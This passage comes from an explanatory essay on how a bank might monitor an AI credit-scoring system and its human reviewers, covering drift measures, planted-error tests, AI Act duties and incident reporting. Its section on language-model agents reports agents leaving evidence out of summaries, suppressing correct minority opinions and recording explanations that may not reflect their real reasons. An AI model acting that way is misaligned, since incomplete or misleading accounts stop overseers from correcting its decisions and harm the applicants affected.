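The total is 0.19. As a rule of thumb, a value below 0.10 needs no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 should be looked at more closely, and a higher value suggests that the model may no longer suit its applicants. But with 20 bands and 200 applicants, chance alone would produce a value of about 0.10.

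The bank can't tell the cause from the index either. It may have advertised to poorer customers, which wouldn't harm the model. Or another lender may have started sending the agency badly labelled payment records, which could lead to hundreds of wrong refusals.

The index also doesn't detect a change in how the features relate to repayment. In a recession, perhaps only 75 of every 100 people with a score of 0.85 would repay. The scores could look the same as before, with an index near zero, while the bank lost money on those loans. The bank would learn this only from repayments, months later.

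Different measures therefore need different timetables. The bank could check score bands weekly and blind reviews monthly, compare groups twice a year, and compare predicted with actual repayment once loans are old enough. More checks mean more false alarms. If the bank checks 20 measures a month and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect about one false alarm a month.

### The loans nobody made

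Repayment records cover only the people who got loans. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues describe the general case, in which a decision determines which outcomes can be observed.

Blind review can miss mistaken refusals, because reviewers can only judge whether a refusal fits the facts and the bank's own criteria. If both the model and the reviewers underrate people who have recently changed jobs, the refusals will look correct. Retraining can preserve the mistake, because the only job-changers the new model learns from are those the bank approved, and they may have been unusual in other ways.

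One remedy is to approve a few applicants at random. Given what the bank earns on repaid loans and loses on defaults, it would expect to lose 0.20 units on each loan to someone with a score of 0.76. By lending to 200 such people, it could estimate their repayment rate to within about 6 percentage points, at a cost of about 40 units. If 176 of them (88%) repaid, the model would clearly be too harsh. But a default also harms the borrower, so the bank should keep these loans small and limit them to applicants who score close to the threshold.

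The bank can also compare its officers. Suppose it assigns files at random. A strict officer approves 20 of 1,000 applicants below the threshold, and 18 repay. A lenient officer approves 150 of another 1,000, and 120 repay. If the lenient officer would have approved everyone the strict one did, her extra 130 approvals produced about 102 repayments, or 78%. That is just below the break-even rate of 80%, so the strict officer didn't lose the bank money by rejecting applicants like these.

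Angelova, Dobbie and Yang similarly used differences between US bail judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). They estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it and 10% did better. A court that knew only the average might take discretion away from all the judges, including the few who used it well.

### Testing the officers

Planting errors is the most direct way to find out whether an officer catches them. Airports have done this for years. Their software adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags, and screeners learn afterwards whether they missed one.

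Planted errors have to be rare, or people will do better on the test than they do in ordinary work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a breast clinic's ordinary work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When some of them later read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. A bank that tested its officers in a training room, with an error in every second file, could easily overestimate how many they catch at their desks.

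A similar test happened by accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, when a software fault miscalculated some of the risk scores shown to staff who screened reports of child neglect. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that the staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even if departing from it required a supervisor's approval. This evidence is encouraging, and more realistic than most laboratory evidence. But these staff, unlike the loan officer, could compare the score with details of the case.

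The bank could mix 100 invented files into three months of work, 50 with errors and 50 without, and remove them before they led to real letters. Without the clean files, an officer who reversed every decision would appear to perform perfectly. If the officers caught 15 of the 50 errors, the estimated detection rate would be 30%, give or take about 13 percentage points. This would be useful for judging the arrangement, but a poor basis for dismissing anyone, because the true rate for an officer who caught 3 out of 10 could be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

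Blind second decisions also show how much the score influences officers. If the bank withholds the score from a random 10% of files, it can compare how often officers refuse with and without it. Suppose they refuse 55% of applicants without the score and 70% with it. The score then raises refusals by 15 percentage points, and it would be hard to argue that it has no material influence.

These measures only help if officers have time to review each file. If ten officers share 3,000 recommended rejections over 20 working days, each gets 15 a day, which takes five hours at 20 minutes a file. Five officers would have only 15 minutes per file, even if they spent the whole of a seven-and-a-half-hour day on reviews. The EDPS recommends that organisations allow for the difficulty of the judgement, since checking what a photograph shows takes less time than deciding whether it shows an offence.

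US laboratories that examine cervical smears already have to combine these measures. Federal rules limit each technician to screening 100 slides a day, require a second look at 10% or more of the cases the technician found normal, and make technicians pass a yearly test on slides with known answers. EU law requires less of banks. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, points out that the GDPR sets no quality requirements for human decision-makers. She wants organisations to include reviewers' performance in their data protection impact assessments, and would also assess reviewers' moral character. A bank can measure a reviewer's catch rate, but it is hard to see how it could measure character fairly.

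### Who reads the results, and when to stop

Somebody has to act on the figures. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often treat an organisational chart as proof of oversight, when they need a named reviewer, a trigger for intervention and a way to escalate problems. At the bank, the results should go to a manager outside the lending department who can suspend the score, with copies to the board and the agency.

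The bank should choose its triggers before it sees any results. It might decide to stop using the score to refuse applicants if the lower end of the estimate for wrong rejections exceeds 5%. In the invented month the lower end was 6.6%, so it would have to stop. It could still approve people while officers examined each proposed refusal from scratch. Reviewing 2,940 files at 20 minutes each would take 980 hours, so the decision to stop shouldn't belong to a manager whose bonus depends on volume.

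The AI Act is vaguer about when a system must be suspended. According to the European Commission's text of Article 26, a deployer must suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk, including to fundamental rights. The deployer must also tell the provider and the market surveillance authority.

| Article | Who | Main duty | Formal start for credit scoring |
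|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Make the system able to log events automatically | 2 December 2027 |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor use, suspend if necessary, keep the logs it controls for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance under a written plan | 2 August 2026 |
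| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents | 2 August 2026 |

These duties probably don't bind the bank or the agency yet, because Articles 72 and 73, like Article 86, depend on the classification of high-risk systems, which has been postponed. The exemption for older systems also covers these duties. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists Articles 72 and 73 as already applicable to AI in regulated products, but the classification of those products starts even later, in August 2028. The GDPR's duty to keep personal data accurate does already apply to both companies.

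Even in 2028 the Act may change little at a bank. Article 26 treats a bank's monitoring duty as fulfilled if the bank complies with financial law on internal governance. A bank could probably comply without estimating how many of its refusals are wrong.

The agency will have to do more, because the European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to actively and systematically collect data on performance throughout a system's life. But the banks hold the data on overrides and repayment, and the article's wording is only that deployers "may" provide such data, so the agency's contracts should require the banks to share it. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, which leaves providers three months to use them.

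### When the provider updates a language model

The agency's model gives the same file the same score until somebody changes it. But if the bank uses a language model to read applicants' bank statements and write a recommendation, the same statement can produce different recommendations on two runs, and the provider may replace the model without changing its name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) documented such a change in GPT-4, whose accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023.

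The bank's record would therefore need the exact model version and its settings, the instructions, and the documents the model read. Before accepting an update, the bank could run 200 saved files with known answers through both versions, several times each. Equal scores wouldn't be enough to show that the versions agree. If each version gets 190 files right but they share only 2 of their 10 errors, 16 of the 200 people would get a different recommendation after the update.

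An AI agent creates a further problem because it chooses its own steps. It might not ask for a payslip, or it might find a letter explaining a missed payment but leave it out of its summary. An officer who sees only the final recommendation can't correct either omission. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) cites research on 3,600 medical cases in which groups of AI agents lost key evidence while combining their findings, and in 24–38% of cases suppressed a correct minority opinion.

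Seck proposes that agents record each step as they take it and that some decisions can't take effect until a human approves them. He tested his design on 11 invented or selected appeals over medical treatment. His design sent its errors to a human, while two standard designs made five or six errors each without flagging them for a human. A designer's test of his own system on 11 cases is a demonstration at most, but counting unflagged errors is a good idea for any monitoring programme. The explanation an agent records may not be the real cause of its decision, so the bank should still test the agent by changing the inputs.

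The European Commission confirms in its FAQ that the Act's rules for AI systems apply to agents, and that a high-risk system may need a new compliance assessment after a substantial modification. An update that significantly changes an older system's design could also end that system's exemption. Providers therefore have a reason to describe their updates as minor, and a deployer's test results could help an authority decide whether they were.

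### Reporting serious incidents

Some faults will have to be reported to the authorities. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted in the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance, covers malfunctions that "directly or indirectly" lead to harms including death, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Because indirect harm counts, a wrong refusal could still fall under the definition even if the loan officer signed it.

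Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a likely link to the system, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authority.

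It is unclear which refusals would qualify. On a literal reading, one file with inaccurate data might breach a law that protects fundamental rights, but if agencies reported every such file, authorities would receive more reports than they could handle. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies the difficulty of applying the threshold uniformly as a key problem. AI CERTs, a certification company, reports that credit scoring that excludes certain groups would qualify under the draft guidance.

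Discrimination of that kind can rarely be tied to a single date. The bank might need six months of reviews to see that it wrongly rejects more women than men, which makes it unclear on which day the bank "becomes aware". A sensible bank would tell the agency when the gap first looks suspicious instead of waiting for statistical certainty.

The agency must then investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An overnight repair to the matching software might destroy evidence of how it failed, so the agency should save a copy first. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the market surveillance authority must also inform bodies such as the equality body.

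### Learning from complaints

After the applicant's successful dispute, the agency should search for other payments it matched by name alone. Otherwise it would do what the Robodebt department did, which was to correct each case but keep using the method. The bank should also look for related errors after blind review, which corrects the 30 wrong rejections it finds but leaves about 264 others uncorrected. If 12 of the 30 involve payments reported by the same lender, the bank can reopen every refusal that relied on that lender's reports.

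Complaints can reveal faults that no reviewer would recognise, but their number is a poor measure of how common those faults are. The bank can test this by checking how many of the 30 people it wrongly refused had complained. If only 4 had, the bank is hearing from about one in eight of the people it wrongly refuses. Complaints might then fall just because the complaints page has become harder to find, even if wrongful refusals have not fallen.

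Staff have to record whether each successful challenge was due to wrong data, a missing fact, a faulty rule or an officer's mistake. The agency can't tell what to fix from an entry such as "Resolved in customer's favour".

### What monitoring costs

At 20 minutes a file, 300 blind reviews take 100 hours a month, less than one full-time employee's hours. The bank would recover some of that cost by lending to good customers it had been turning away. A lender with 50 applications a month can't produce meaningful statistics, and would do better to review every refusal or rely on pooled results.

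The harm to staff is harder to measure. A system that records which screens an officer opens, and for how long, can show that nobody read the payment records, but managers can also use it to discipline slow workers. Officers who know they are being timed may leave files open while they do something else, which makes the data useless as well as intrusive. The bank could use these records only in aggregate, except when someone challenges a decision and the individual officer's record is needed. An officer who never reads anything might then go unnoticed for a while, but missed planted errors would still show that the arrangement was failing.

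The logs also contain financial details of thousands of people who never became customers. The appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping*, a guide for engineers, advises organisations to define who can access logs and under what conditions. The GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, but if a bank deletes the record of what its officer did, the applicant loses her best evidence that the officer's review was a formality. The bank could keep the full record for as long as she can challenge the refusal, suspend deletion if she does, and afterwards keep only the statistics.
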